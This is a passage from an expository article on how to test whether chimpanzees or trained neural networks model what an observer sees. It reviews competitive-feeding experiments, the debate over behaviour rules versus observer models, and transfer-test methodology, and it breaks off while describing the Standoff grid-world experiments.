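# Novelty and transfer as evidence that a trained agent models its observer

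## What it means to say that an agent models its observer

An agent models its observer when it has an internal state that represents what the observer sees or knows, and uses that state to decide what to do. The agent may be an animal, a child or a trained program. Psychologists have argued about such abilities since 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a "theory of mind", their term for inferring another individual's mental states. Nobody can see a mental state, so an agent that knows what its observer can see may behave exactly like one that has only learned how to act when the observer's head points in a given direction.

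### The competitive feeding task

Much of the argument relies on one experimental set-up, a contest over food between two chimpanzees. They wait in cages on either side of a middle cage, where an experimenter puts food while one or both watch from under a partly raised door. One chimpanzee is dominant and takes practically all the food it can see and reach. The other, the subordinate, eats what the dominant misses or reaches too late. The subordinate is the agent and the dominant is the observer. In *Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind*, Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues describe a software version, a grid world in which a learning program plays the subordinate against a scripted rival.

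In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000), Hare, Call and colleagues set out two pieces of food for a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee. Both animals could see one piece, but only the subordinate could see the other, which lay behind a small opaque barrier. The subordinate got a short head start, so it had to choose before it saw which way the dominant would go. Subordinates took the hidden piece more often than the visible one (P < 0.01, eight animals), according to Call's review *Chimpanzee social cognition* (2001). The preference disappeared when the team replaced the opaque barrier with a transparent one.

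Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, then tested whether the subordinate takes account of what the dominant saw a few moments ago, rather than what it can see now. The experimenter put one piece of fruit behind one of two opaque cloth bags two metres apart, always on the subordinate's side, so that the bag hid it from the dominant. The subordinate watched everything, including whether the dominant's door was open. In the uninformed condition, that door stayed shut while the experimenter placed the fruit. In the misinformed condition, the dominant saw the fruit go behind one bag, then its door closed and the experimenter moved the fruit to the other bag. Each condition had a control in which the dominant watched the whole procedure. Afterwards, the dominant's door stayed shut until the subordinate set a hand on the floor of the middle cage, so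 the subordinate could not base its choice on the dominant's behaviour.

Nine subordinates took part in 33 pairings with dominants, and each pair had four trials per condition. Subordinates got more food when the dominant was uninformed or misinformed than in the matching controls (Wilcoxon test, T = 36, N = 8, P < 0.01 for both comparisons). A T of 36 is the largest value possible with eight animals, so every subordinate whose scores differed did better against the dominant that lacked the information. Scores did not change over the four sessions, which is evidence against learning during the experiment. In a follow-up, the team swapped the dominant during a 90-second pause, and subordinates got more food against a newcomer than against the original witness (T = 28, N = 7, again the maximum).

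The most direct version of the test failed. Two pieces of food were hidden behind the bags, and the dominant knew where only one of them was, but subordinates showed no preference for the other. Hare and colleagues suggest this was because many dominants had started following the subordinate to whichever bag it approached, which happened in 34% of trials overall. If a dominant is going to follow the subordinate anyway, what it has seen makes no difference. This explanation is reasonable, but it was offered after the results were known. The 2001 evidence therefore rests on subordinates' decisions about whether to approach at all, not on choices between food the dominant knew about and food it didn't.

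The amount of food an animal obtains is also a poor measure of what it was aiming at. *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?* (Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli, 2002) repeated the 2000 study with seven other chimpanzees and reproduced half of its findings. Subordinates again ended up with more hidden food than visible food, but they did not reach for the hidden piece first. They got more hidden food because the dominant had typically taken the visible piece. The same problem affects the 2001 experiment, where a misinformed dominant may run to the wrong bag and leave the food to the subordinate.

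A cleaner measure is whether the subordinate set out at all. Subordinates held back more often in the control than against an uninformed dominant (T = 36, N = 8, P < 0.01). In the misinformed condition, six of seven animals differed in the same direction, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.109). Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008), in *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe*, attribute the failed replication to a testing area that was too small, and cite a later experiment in which new chimpanzees showed the original preference at the correct spacing.

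### Two policies that make the same choices

If the chimpanzees did choose well, one explanation is that the subordinate has an observer model, a state that represents what the dominant sees or knows and that the subordinate could also use with other cues and in other tasks. The alternative is that it follows a behaviour rule, a learned link from visible cues, such as head direction, to a response, without representing what the dominant sees. Kaminski and colleagues describe one such rule that the controls of the 2001 study do not rule out: if a dominant orients to food in a particular place, avoid that food.

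Each explanation can be written out as a policy, which in machine learning means a complete recipe from what an agent has perceived to what it does next. For the behaviour rule:

1. While the experimenter places or moves food, mark every place where this dominant's face pointed at food with nothing opaque in between.
2. At the moment of choice, look at where the food is now.
3. If that place carries a mark for this dominant, keep away. Otherwise go.

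For the observer model:

1. From the doors, the barriers and the dominant's position, work out whether the dominant can see the food.
2. If it can, record that place as where this dominant takes the food to be. If it cannot, leave the record as it was; at the start it is empty.
3. At the moment of choice, predict that the dominant will head for the place in the record, or has no particular place to head for if the record is empty.
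4. Keep away from food in the predicted place. Otherwise go.

The table runs both policies through the trials described so far. A and B are the two hiding places.

| Trial | Behaviour rule | Observer model | Choice under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One piece in the open, one behind an opaque barrier | Only the open piece has a mark | Dominant knows only of the open piece | Take the hidden piece |
| Same, with a transparent barrier | Both pieces have marks | Dominant knows of both | No preference |
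| Food goes to A, door shut | No mark | Record empty | Go |
| Food goes to A, dominant watching | Mark at A | Record says A | Keep away |
| Dominant sees food at A, misses the move to B | Mark at A, none at B | Record says A | Go to B |
| Dominant sees food at A and the move to B | Marks at A and B | Record says B | Keep away |
| A dominant that saw nothing replaces the witness | No mark for the newcomer | Record empty for the newcomer | Go |

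More trials of these kinds would not distinguish the policies. Hare and colleagues did exclude a cruder rule, on which the subordinate holds back after seeing the dominant stare at food. The dominant watched the first hiding in both the misinformed condition and its control, yet the subordinates fared differently in the two. That result does not exclude a rule tied to a particular place.

The policies choose different actions on some trials outside the table. Suppose the dominant sees food at A, sees it move to B, and then misses its return to A. A subordinate following the rule stays away from A because A still carries a mark, while one using the model goes to A because it expects the dominant to head for B. Kaminski and colleagues designed a different trial for the same purpose, in which a chimpanzee and a competitor took turns choosing among three cups. Two of the cups held food, and the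 competitor had seen only one of the two pieces go in. The rule predicts that the chimpanzee will avoid the piece the competitor saw, whoever chooses first. An animal that infers what the competitor has already taken should avoid that piece only when choosing second.

The ten chimpanzees followed the second pattern, eight of them on the first trial. The effect was modest. When they chose one of the two baited cups, they took the piece hidden from the competitor about 59% of the time if they chose second and 50% if they chose first. A sceptic can still amend the rule to something like "avoid food a rival has faced, once that rival has had a turn". New cases are therefore important evidence, because the agent has had no chance to learn an amendment for them.

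The rule above already contains some geometry, since it takes account of opaque things between face and food. Call distinguishes an observer model from such a rule using the psychologist Andrew Whiten's idea of an "intervening variable", a single state that many cues feed into and that governs many responses. An agent with five cues and four responses needs twenty links if it learns each pairing separately, but nine if they all run through one state. On this view, an observer model need not involve any insight into what seeing feels like, and Call stops short of crediting chimpanzees with that insight.

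Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli, two psychologists sceptical of the animal evidence, proposed a formal definition in 2007. As Michelson and colleagues restate it, a theory of mind is a function, $f_{ToM}$, that an agent may use to infer the mental state of another agent. Because the function makes an inference, its output must depend only on the perceptual inputs available to the agent using it. The definition doesn't specify how the function works or what it is for, so it can apply to a brain or a program. Penn and Povinelli's standard of evidence is much stricter. Behaviour counts only if it shows that the agent needed such a function, beyond the cognitive work it could have done without one. They gave competitive feeding as an example of a task that doesn't meet this standard. The table shows why, since every choice in it follows from marks on places.

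Taken literally, the standard is impossible to meet, because for any finite list of choices, someone can write a rule that produces it. The standard becomes usable when the rival rules are limited to those the agent could plausibly have acquired from its own history.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

To say that an agent "takes the observer into account" may mean only that its behaviour depends on the observer. Hare, Addessi and colleagues (2003), in *Do capuchin monkeys know what conspecifics do and do not see?*, gave capuchins the two-piece task and released the dominant and the subordinate at the same time. Subordinates took 76.3% of the food hidden from the dominant and 2.7% of the food visible to it. But when they had a head start, they no longer went for the hidden piece first. The most likely explanation is that they had been watching where the dominant went and going somewhere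 else, which doesn't require knowing what it could see.

A stronger claim is that the agent tracks the observer's visual access, meaning whether the observer can see a given thing or event. This requires the agent's behaviour to vary with what the observer sees or has seen, even when the observer's behaviour provides no cue to this. The chimpanzees' choices while facing a closed door are evidence for this claim. However, the claim is only about a pattern in behaviour and leaves open what produces it. The behaviour rule set out above also tracks visual access on every trial in the table.

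The strongest claim is that the agent represents the observer's beliefs. An observer may have a true belief about where something is, a false belief, or no belief, and an agent that represents beliefs must treat these three cases differently when the difference matters. Michelson and colleagues liken the misinformed condition to the Sally–Anne test, a false-belief test for children in which one doll moves another doll's marble while the owner is away and the child says where the owner will look. But the subordinate should go for the food whether the dominant is misinformed or uninformed, so it can succeed by registering only that the dominant did not see the food arrive where it now is.

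Kaminski and colleagues designed a second study in which ignorance of an event and false belief call for different choices. The competitor saw a good reward go under one of three cups. The experimenter then blocked the competitor's view and either lifted the reward and put it back or shifted it to another cup. The competitor chose first, out of the subject's sight, and the subject could then try for the good reward or settle for a poorer one at its side. The competitor had probably taken the good reward after a lift, because its belief was still true, and had probably missed it after a shift, because its belief was now false.

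Six-year-old children went for the good reward more often after the unseen shift than after the unseen lift (p = 0.027). The eight chimpanzees did not distinguish between these two cases, but they went for the good reward more often when the competitor had not seen the final placement than when it had (p = 0.006). The chimpanzees were sensitive to what the competitor had seen but showed no sign, in this task, of working out what it wrongly believed.

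In 2001, Hare and colleagues had suggested, without making any claim about beliefs, that a subordinate might "rewind the tape", recalling what the dominant saw during the hiding and acting as if the dominant were looking at that scene now. An animal that did this would have a limited observer model, able to represent what the other has seen but not what the other gets wrong.

### The terms for trained programs

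A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples, the training data. Developers hold back some examples to test the network. A network that does well on this held-out data has learned more than a list of answers. But the held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples. If that source produces only the kinds of trials in the table, a network that has learned the behaviour rule and a network with an observer model can both score perfectly.

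In reinforcement learning, a program learns from a number called a reward, which it receives after acting, rather than from correct answers. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. In the grid world of Michelson and colleagues, reaching a treat brings a reward and opening an empty box can bring a small penalty. These rewards don't directly favor a program that models its observer over one that earns as much by following a rule without such a model.

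A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from what came before, usually on a very large part of the public web. Developers then train it further, often by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The web contains a great deal of talk about who saw what, along with published accounts of experiments like these, so finding out which trials are new to a language model is a research problem of its own. With a caged chimpanzee, an experimenter can at least try to list the situations it has met before.

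## Why success in new cases counts as evidence

An experimenter who has such a list can test the agent on something that is not on it. In *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, Heyes (1998) explained how this kind of test could reveal a concept of a mental state. She reviewed two decades of research on apes and monkeys and concluded that every positive result could have occurred by chance or without the animals thinking about mental states. She recommended a method called triangulation, in which the experimenter trains the agent to tell two kinds of situation apart, then changes the visible cues and checks whether the agent's choices stay the same.

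### Triangulation

Her example was an experiment that Povinelli and colleagues published in 1990, which Heyes (2014) describes in detail in *Animal mindreading*. A chimpanzee saw that food was going into one of four cups but could not see which. One trainer, the Knower, was in the room at the time, and another, the Guesser, came in afterwards. The Knower then pointed at the right cup, the Guesser pointed at one of the other three, and the chimpanzee could search one cup. The trainers switched roles at random from trial to trial, so a preference for one person would not have helped. Two chimpanzees learned to follow the Knower. In the transfer test, both trainers stayed in the room while the food went into a cup, but the Guesser had a bag over his head.

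Heyes's argument has four premises:

1. In training, a mental state X (knowing where the food is) always goes with a visible cue A (having been in the room), and the contrasting state Y (not knowing) always goes with cue B (having been outside). Good choices therefore don't reveal whether the agent is using the states or the cues.
2. In the transfer test, X goes with a different cue, C (a bare head), and Y with D (a bag over the head). Cues A and B are now useless, because both trainers were in the room.
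3. The agent goes on choosing as before, without having learned about C and D during the test.
4. The most plausible account of what links A to C, and B to D, is that they are signs of X and Y.

If all four hold, there is evidence that the agent has applied concepts of X and Y.

The third premise failed in the 1990 study. The chimpanzees preferred the Knower over the 30 transfer trials overall, but they performed at chance on the first five. They may have learned a second rule, about bags, during the transfer trials. Heyes proposed scattering a few transfer trials among the ordinary ones and rewarding the animal on either all or none of them, whatever it chose, so that the rewards could not teach it which choice was correct.

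The fourth premise is harder to establish. A person who is in the room and a person with a bare head are alike in what they know, but also in having nothing between their eyes and the cups. Heyes expected the evidence to build up over several tests, "each of which is fallible, but in a different way", rather than expecting one experiment to exclude every such similarity.

### The same argument in numbers

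The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed result if that hypothesis is true. Dividing one hypothesis's likelihood by a rival's shows how strongly the result favours the first over the second.

Suppose an agent faces 20 transfer trials with two options each. With an observer model it would still make some mistakes, so say that it would succeed on 85% of trials. With a rule about who was in the room, it would have nothing to go on when both people were in the room, so it would guess and succeed on 50%. It succeeds on 17:

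$$\frac{P(\text{17 of 20} \mid \text{observer model})}{P(\text{17 of 20} \mid \text{behaviour rule})} = \frac{0.85^{17} \times 0.15^{3}}{0.5^{20}} \approx 223$$

The result favours the observer model by about 220 to 1. Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.85/0.5, or 1.7, and each failure multiplies it by 0.15/0.5, or 0.3.

Both hypotheses predict the same success rate on familiar trials. If that rate is 85%, each success multiplies the ratio by 0.85/0.85 and each failure multiplies it by 0.15/0.15. Both factors equal 1, so a thousand familiar trials, such as those in the earlier table, would leave the ratio unchanged.

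The ratio of 220 to 1 depends heavily on the assumption that an agent following the rule can only guess. An animal that has learned to trust people who were in the room might also trust people with bare heads because the two look similar. If that resemblance alone led it to choose correctly 70% of the time, the same 17 successes would favour the observer model by only about 3 to 1.

| Successes out of 20 | Rule leaves the agent guessing (50%) | Rule partly carries over (70%) |
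|---|---|---|
| 10 | 840 to 1 for the rule | 150 to 1 for the rule |
| 14 | 1.2 to 1 for the observer model | 4 to 1 for the rule |
| 17 | 220 to 1 for the observer model | 3 to 1 for the observer model |
| 20 | 41,000 to 1 for the observer model | 49 to 1 for the observer model |

Anything that raises the rule's expected success on the new trials shrinks the ratio in the same way, including contamination, where the training data already contain the test or something like it.

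How probable each hypothesis is after the evidence also depends on how probable it seemed beforehand. Someone who considered the rule 100 times as probable as the observer model should, after seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 220 in favor of the observer model, consider the observer model about twice as probable as the rule.

### The logical problem

A sceptic can replace the rule about rooms with a more abstract one. In the feeding contest it would be "avoid food with an unobstructed line to the rival's eyes", and with the cups, "trust the person whose eyes had an unobstructed line to the food". This rule covers rooms, bags, barriers and closed eyes. Like the observer model, it predicts 85% success on the transfer trials, so the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever the agent scores.

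Povinelli and the psychologist Jennifer Vonk argued in 2004 that the same thing happens with every experiment of this type, an objection that became known as the logical problem. Halina (2015) sets out the reasoning in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals* ("mindreading" is the field's word for attributing mental states to others). An agent can't observe mental states directly, so one that attributes sight to a rival must infer from some visible situation, *s*, that the rival is in a mental state, *m*, and must expect *m* to lead to some behaviour, *b*. But an agent that knows that *s* leads to *m*, and *m* to *b*, also knows enough to go straight from *s* to *b*. So whenever an observer model would succeed, a rule linking *s* directly to *b* would succeed too.

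Cleverer experiments do not obviously help. Buckner's *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* examines a design by the philosopher Robert Lurz, who wanted a task that an animal could not solve with a rule about line of sight. A subordinate chimpanzee learns that a dominant takes real yellow bananas but ignores fake orange ones. It also learns, while alone and with objects other than bananas, that a red transparent barrier makes yellow things look orange. It then finds a yellow banana behind a red barrier, with the dominant on the far side. If the subordinate follows a line-of-sight rule, it should stay away, since the dominant has a clear line of sight to a yellow banana. If it works out how the banana looks to the dominant, it should take the banana.

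Buckner found a rule that also leads to the second prediction. Suppose the subordinate groups "yellow thing behind a red barrier" with "orange thing in the open", because at first sight it would act the same way toward both. It has seen the dominant ignore orange bananas, so it will expect the dominant to ignore this one, without considering how things look to the dominant. The rule is complicated, but Lurz's explanation also requires the animal to learn the same groupings from the same experiences.

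### One state behind many cues and responses

One reply is to look for Whiten's intervening variable, a single state that links many cues to many responses. In a commentary printed with Heyes's 1998 article, Whiten pointed out that triangulation tests only half of this, because it changes the cues but keeps the response the same. An animal could therefore pass by using a few simple rules that all lead to one action.

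Whiten therefore wanted experimenters to vary the responses too. A chimpanzee that registers "she knows there is food at that spot" should not bother to race a dominant there, or to act as if the spot were empty while the dominant is around. If the other animal is instead a partner, the chimpanzee has no need to signal that the food is there. Whiten accepted that a test of this kind would never be conclusive and would probably take more than one experiment.

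Heyes tested the criterion on an imaginary chimpanzee called Arthur. Arthur responds correctly when he has seen a rival hide food, and when he has seen the rival watch someone else hide it. One day he sees the rival watching a third animal glance repeatedly at a spot, and he slows his approach to that spot, although he has never lost food after seeing this cue. By Whiten's criterion, this is evidence of a single state behind all three cues. Heyes gives two other explanations. The new scene may look enough like the old ones for the old response to carry over. Or Arthur may already have linked glancing with hiding, because animals that hide food tend to glance at the place before and afterwards. Rats form indirect links of this sort in conditioning experiments. Under either explanation, the rule is more likely to succeed on the new cue, as in the right-hand column of the table.

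Given her objection, the new cues must look different from the old ones and must not have occurred together with them. This is hard to arrange, but an experimenter can work towards it. The abstract rule is a bigger difficulty for Whiten. His criterion excludes a collection of separate links between cues and responses, but "unobstructed line to the rival's eyes" could itself be a single state that connects them, and that state has nothing to do with minds.

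In earlier experiments, chimpanzees stealing food from a human strongly preferred an opaque tunnel to a transparent one, and a quiet trapdoor to a noisy one. A rule about lines of sight explains the first preference but not the second. The philosopher Elliott Sober suggested giving each animal both tasks close together, a test discussed in *Snipping or Editing?* (Andrews, 2016). If a single thought, such as "he will notice me", leads to both choices, an animal that passes one task should be more likely to pass the other. If the animal has two unrelated rules, success on one task should not predict success on the other.

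Andrews doubts that this would settle the question, because a chimpanzee could connect the two tasks through a concept of detection that isn't a concept of a mental state. Litmus paper, for example, detects acid without having a mind. The chimpanzee might have learned that it keeps food when it goes undetected, and that barriers and silence both help it avoid detection.

This defence concedes a lot, however, because an internal state that registers what a rival would see or hear, and that guides the agent in several tasks, is close to what defenders of the observer model had in mind. Andrews notes that on a weak reading of the logical problem, evidence for such a state would be evidence of mindreading. In 2007 even Penn and Povinelli allowed that an animal reads minds if it can treat different-looking behaviours as the same because the same mental state lies behind them.

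### Is the problem special to mindreading?

Halina argues that the logical problem is an old puzzle about science in general, which the philosopher Carl Hempel described in 1958 and called the theoretician's dilemma. If a theory about unobservable things connects one observation with another, a law that connects the two observations directly could replace it. Hempel did not conclude that scientists should give up unobservable things, since being able to do without them is not a reason to give them up. Halina says the same about the unobservable states that a chimpanzee may attribute to its rivals.

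This is a good answer to the claim that the experiments are worthless because some rule always fits. But it only shows that we shouldn't accept the rule by default, and the observer model still needs evidence of its own. Halina finds this evidence by applying John Stuart Mill's method of agreement to many experiments together, looking for the one factor that all cases of an effect have in common. Chimpanzees treat others as unable to see when those others face away, have their eyes closed or have a barrier blocking their view. If these situations share no visible feature, the best explanation is that the animals group them by what the other can see.

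Halina accepts that a shared visible feature would undermine the argument, but thinks the experiments have controlled for one. This seems too confident, because turning away, closing the eyes and standing behind a barrier all break an unobstructed line from open eyes to the object, which is the feature the sceptics propose. The noisy trapdoor is better evidence because it doesn't involve a line of gaze.

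Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, makes a different argument, that data can fit a hypothesis without being good evidence for it. Suppose someone weighs 50 kilograms both before and after a marathon, on a scale that registers only changes of a kilogram or more. The readings are good evidence that the runner did not lose five kilograms, but no evidence that the runner did not lose 600 grams, because the scale would have shown 50 either way. Data support a hypothesis only if they come from a test that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. Defenders of the observer model predicted the results of their experiments and could have been wrong. Halina compares sceptics to a man who shoots at a board and then paints a target around the holes, because they usually wrote a rule to fit the results after the experiment.

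Suppose that, before the test, a rule-following agent had a 1 in 10 chance of having learned the abstract rule in training and a 9 in 10 chance of having learned the narrow one. The likelihood for rule-followers as a group is then the weighted average of the likelihoods under the two rules, and 17 successes out of 20 favour the observer model over the group by about 10 to 1. The earlier ratio was 1 only because the sceptic picked the best-fitting member of the group after seeing the score.

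But those 17 successes eliminate only the narrow rule. They leave the observer model and the abstract rule exactly as probable, relative to each other, as they were before. An experiment that would come out the same under both hypotheses is like the scale in Halina's example, which can't register 600 grams. Preferring one hypothesis requires either a trial on which their predictions differ or a reason to think that the agent's history would have produced one rather than the other.

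### What it takes to represent seeing

Buckner argues that the logical problem, if it worked, would prove too much. People recognise cows by their appearance, mooing and smell. A horse in a convincing cow costume, with a hidden loudspeaker and some manure, would fool anyone, so the concept of a cow matches those signs more reliably than it matches cows. Yet hardly anybody concludes that people can think only about cow-like signs. A theory of representation has to explain how a thought can be about the cow itself, and the same theory would apply to a chimpanzee's thoughts about seeing.

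Buckner favours an explanation from the philosopher Fred Dretske, which depends on how an agent's use of signs changes as it learns. On this account, a state represents seeing if the agent can add new signs of seeing, can combine them in new settings, and tends to revise them in ways that make it better at tracking what others really see. The agent can still make mistakes, and its ability may be limited to certain situations.

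Buckner suggests several experiments on this basis. One would test whether an animal can learn that a blind rival's gaze is no threat. Another would have the subordinate look into an enclosure from two places, seeing only the barriers from one and only the food from the other. It would have to combine the two views to choose safely, and it could not see the dominant's eyes from either place.

These experiments could distinguish a fixed rule about lines to the eyes from an observer model. The rule predicts that the subordinate will go on avoiding food in front of a blind rival, whereas an animal with an observer model could stop. The sign of blindness would have to come from outside the feeding contest, because an animal that took the food a few times without being attacked might simply learn to ignore that rival's gaze.

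A sceptic could accept all this and still say that the animal's learning is aimed at lines of gaze rather than at seeing. Buckner answers that a dominant's line of gaze matters to a subordinate only as a sign of what the dominant sees, since the dominant attacks because it sees the food. He does not think this reasoning works in every case. Chimpanzees choose stones for cracking nuts as if they took account of weight, but the effort of lifting a stone matters to them in itself, so they may be tracking only the effort. The argument is more persuasive for seeing, but it depends on a view of what representation is, and Buckner accepts that someone with a stricter view could agree about all the data and still reject the conclusion.

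### Replacing the observer with an arrow

Heyes thinks both sides have spent too long on behaviour rules. She would keep the rules that evidence supports or could support, and add a kind of explanation the debate has neglected. Ordinary processes of attention, memory and learning can make an agent look as if it is thinking about minds, an effect she calls submentalising. One way to detect this is to replace the observer with an object that cannot see.

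Heyes's main example comes from research on human adults. In an experiment by Dana Samson and colleagues (2010), people judged how many dots were on the walls of a pictured room, where a human figure stood facing left or right. They were slower and less accurate when the figure could see fewer dots than they could. They seemed to be keeping track of the figure's view without being asked to. Heyes and her colleagues then replaced the figure with an arrow, and the effect was just as strong. Since an arrow can't see, the figure may have had its effect simply by drawing attention to one side of the room.

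The effect should have weakened with the arrow if it came from tracking what the figure saw, and stayed the same if it came from attention. The control therefore separated two explanations that the first experiment could not. Heyes recommends similar controls in animal studies, as well as tests on species that nobody expects to read minds, such as pigeons in a task designed for ravens.

However, this method does not distinguish an observer model from the abstract rule. An agent that responds to lines from a rival's eyes would ignore an object without eyes, just as an agent with an observer model would. Halina agrees with Heyes that alternative explanations need independent support, but objects that Heyes sometimes proposes one without citing evidence that the process works that way in the species concerned.

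### Why failure is weaker evidence

The table overstates how strongly 10 successes count against an observer model. Its ratio of 840 to 1 against, which is stronger than the ratio in favor after 17 successes, assumes that any agent with an observer model would reach 85% on the new trials. Such an agent might do worse for many reasons. It may not notice the new cue or understand what the cue does, or it may find the equipment frightening.

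Suppose there is an even chance that something of this kind goes wrong and reduces an agent with an observer model to guessing. Seventeen successes still favour the observer model by about 110 to 1, which is half the ratio without that possibility. Ten successes now count against it by only 2 to 1, so a failure loses nearly all its value as evidence.

In 1996, for example, Povinelli and Timothy Eddy reported that chimpanzees were generally insensitive to whether an experimenter could see them. The chimpanzees had to choose which of two people to beg from, a decision they seldom face, and they needed hundreds of training trials to learn that they had to choose. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello ran a similar study in 2004 with only one person present at a time, so the chimpanzees needed no training, and they were more sensitive than the earlier results had suggested.

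An agent may also know what its observer can probably see and act as if it did not. Buckner, in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, points out that an animal in danger from an angry dominant should run at the slightest sign of anger, even if most of these signs are false alarms. Likewise, if a subordinate estimates a one-in-five chance that the dominant can see a piece of food, and a beating would do it ten times as much harm as the food would do it good, it should leave the food alone. An experimenter who counts only its choices would record that it failed to distinguish hidden food from visible food.

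The psychologist Thomas Zentall overstated the point when he wrote, in another commentary on Heyes's article, that "only positive evidence is interpretable". Repeated failures count for more when the same animals pass a task that makes all the same demands except the one about the observer, because a mishap is then less likely to explain the failures. Failures are also less likely to be published, so the published successes probably look more impressive than they should.

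### Why parsimony does not settle the matter

Sceptics and defenders of the observer model have each claimed that their hypothesis is simpler, and so preferable when both fit the data equally well. Sceptics say that a rule goes directly from what the agent perceives to what it does, while the observer model adds a step in between. Defenders say that one observer model can replace many separate rules. Which is simpler depends on what one counts, because the observer model needs fewer links than a collection of separate rules but has one more layer. It does not need fewer links than the abstract rule, which also runs everything through a single state. Andrews adds that animals with the same history have had the same things to learn from, so the two explanations may need equally many learned associations.

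Premack and Woodruff joked that an ape must be a "mentalist" because it is not clever enough to be a behaviourist. Heyes replied that an animal can follow a rule about behaviour without knowing any theory of behaviour, and that nobody has measured whether this takes less intelligence than attributing mental states. An explanation is also not more likely to be true because people find it easier to understand, since that depends on what they have studied.

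Heyes, following Sober, argues that even if one explanation is clearly simpler, preferring it also requires a reason to expect simpler processes to be more common in primate social behaviour in particular. Simplicity leaves the likelihood ratio at 1, so it can only change the prior odds, and any reason for changing those has to come from evidence about how agents of that kind learn.

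## What has to be new, and how small trained agents cope

A transfer test can expose a behaviour rule only if the rule leads to the wrong choice on the new trials. In a task like the feeding contest, the experimenter can change six things, and each change exposes different rules.

| What is new | Example | Rules it excludes | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The individual observer | A dominant the subordinate has never met | Rules about one animal's habits | Rules about cues that all dominants share, such as head direction |
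| The observer's senses or habits | A blind dominant, or one that prefers small pieces | Rules that treat every observer alike | Rules that predict each observer from its own past choices |
| The barrier | A hedge in place of a cloth bag | Rules about how one barrier looks | "Avoid food with an unobstructed line to the rival's eyes" |
| The state of informedness | A misinformed dominant, after training with informed and uninformed ones | Separate rules for each familiar state | "The rival will go to the last place where it faced food" |
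| The role | A thief that now has to hide food | Rules that link cues to the actions of one role | Rules that predict where a rival will go from where it has looked |
| The response | Following the dominant to food instead of avoiding it | Rules that link a cue directly to avoidance | A single state that registers lines of gaze and feeds several responses |

A new individual is the easiest change to make and the least informative. Testing with a stranger will reveal a subordinate that has only learned that one dominant always goes left, but not one that has learned to respond to head direction, because that rule also works with strangers.

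Giving observers different senses makes the test harder, because two observers in the same posture can then know different things. A rule based on lines to the eyes gives the wrong answer for a dominant that can't see beyond two metres, just as it does for Buckner's blind rival. Here too, the agent has to learn about the difference outside the feeding contest.

Testing the agent with a new barrier excludes rules about bags or doors, but the rule about unobstructed lines still works if the agent can see that the barrier is opaque. To exclude that rule too, an experimenter needs barriers that look alike except for an arbitrary mark but differ in whether the observer can see through them.

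A new state of informedness is the most direct test of whether an agent tracks beliefs, though some rules also pass it. When food returns unseen to its first hiding place, the rule that marks every place fails, but a rule that keeps only the latest mark passes. This second rule comes close to being an observer model, and their predictions differ only when the observer learns something without facing food. Suppose the dominant sees food go into A and later sees that A is empty. An agent following the rule would still expect the dominant to go to A, because the latest mark is there, while an agent that represents what the dominant knows would not.

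Michelson and colleagues discuss a change of role in western scrub-jays, birds that store food and tend to move it if a competitor was watching. Jays that have stolen food are more likely to do this. Experience as a thief apparently affects how a jay behaves as a storer, but models without mental states can produce the same pattern. Changing the role can also make a task too easy. If the subordinate in the grid world becomes the dominant and nothing else changes, it should take the larger treat, as it would alone.

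To change the response, they propose that when the dominant reaches a treat, the treat stays in place and takes on its maximum value for the subordinate, which should therefore go where the dominant goes. An experimenter could teach the agent these new payoffs using a dominant that sees everything, then test it with one that has missed a swap. An agent that has linked lines of gaze to avoidance would respond incorrectly. One that predicts where the dominant is heading would only need to use that prediction differently.

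### Controls for a transfer claim

A new case stays new for only a few trials, so the first ones matter most, as the Knower and Guesser experiment showed. Each animal has only one first trial for each kind of novelty, so an experimenter who reports first trials separately may need many animals to get a clear result.

The agent must also learn nothing from rewards during the test. This is easier to ensure with a neural network, because its developers can freeze its weights. A network with memory can still adapt within an episode, however, so the test should also withhold the outcomes of earlier trials.

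Neither precaution helps if the best action on the new trials is the one that training already favoured. Suppose an agent has learned to take the smaller treat whenever a rival is present, and the smaller treat is still the best choice on 90 of 100 new trials. This agent scores 90%, while an agent with an observer model that makes mistakes on 15% of trials scores 85%, so the total ranks them in the wrong order. On the other ten trials, the first agent gets nothing right and the second gets eight or nine. The experimenter should report these ten trials separately because they show the difference between the two agents. A score well below chance on them is evidence of a rule, because a confused agent would sometimes guess correctly.

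A low score also needs a control. Running the same sequence of events without an observer shows whether the agent has simply lost track of the food.

### The Standoff experiments

In *Standoff* (2024), Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues ran transfer tests of this kind on small neural networks. In their grid world, the agent and a scripted opponent, the observer, face each other across five boxes. Two treats of different sizes go into the boxes one at a time, and up to two swaps may follow, in which treats change boxes. The treats involved are briefly visible during each event. A wall sometimes blocks the observer's view, and the agent can see when it does. The observer then heads for the best treat it has seen. It is closer to the boxes and would reach any of them first, so the agent should choose the best treat that the observer is not heading for.

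The observer may have a true belief, a false belief or no belief about where each treat is, which makes nine combinations. In the three where the observer knows where the larger treat is, the agent should take the smaller one. In the other six, the agent should usually take the larger one.

The exceptions arise when the observer picks the right box by accident. Suppose the larger treat goes into a box while the wall is up, the smaller one goes into another box in full view, and the two then switch places behind the wall. The observer heads for the box where it saw the smaller treat, which now holds the larger one, so the agent should take the smaller. Such accidents occur in 34.5% of the trials in which the observer has no belief about the larger treat and a false belief about the smaller, and in 20% or less of the trials in every other state.

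The team also ran trials with no opponent, where the larger treat is always the right choice. They sorted these by what an opponent would have known if present, which made 18 conditions in all. Varying the order, timing and location of events produced 47,040 different trials.

The network was a convolutional LSTM, which scans each snapshot of the grid for local patterns and carries a memory from one snapshot to the next. It had no component designed to represent beliefs. It took five snapshots as input and chose one of the five boxes, and the team supplied the correct answer during training. For each set of conditions, they trained three copies from different random starting values and averaged the scores.

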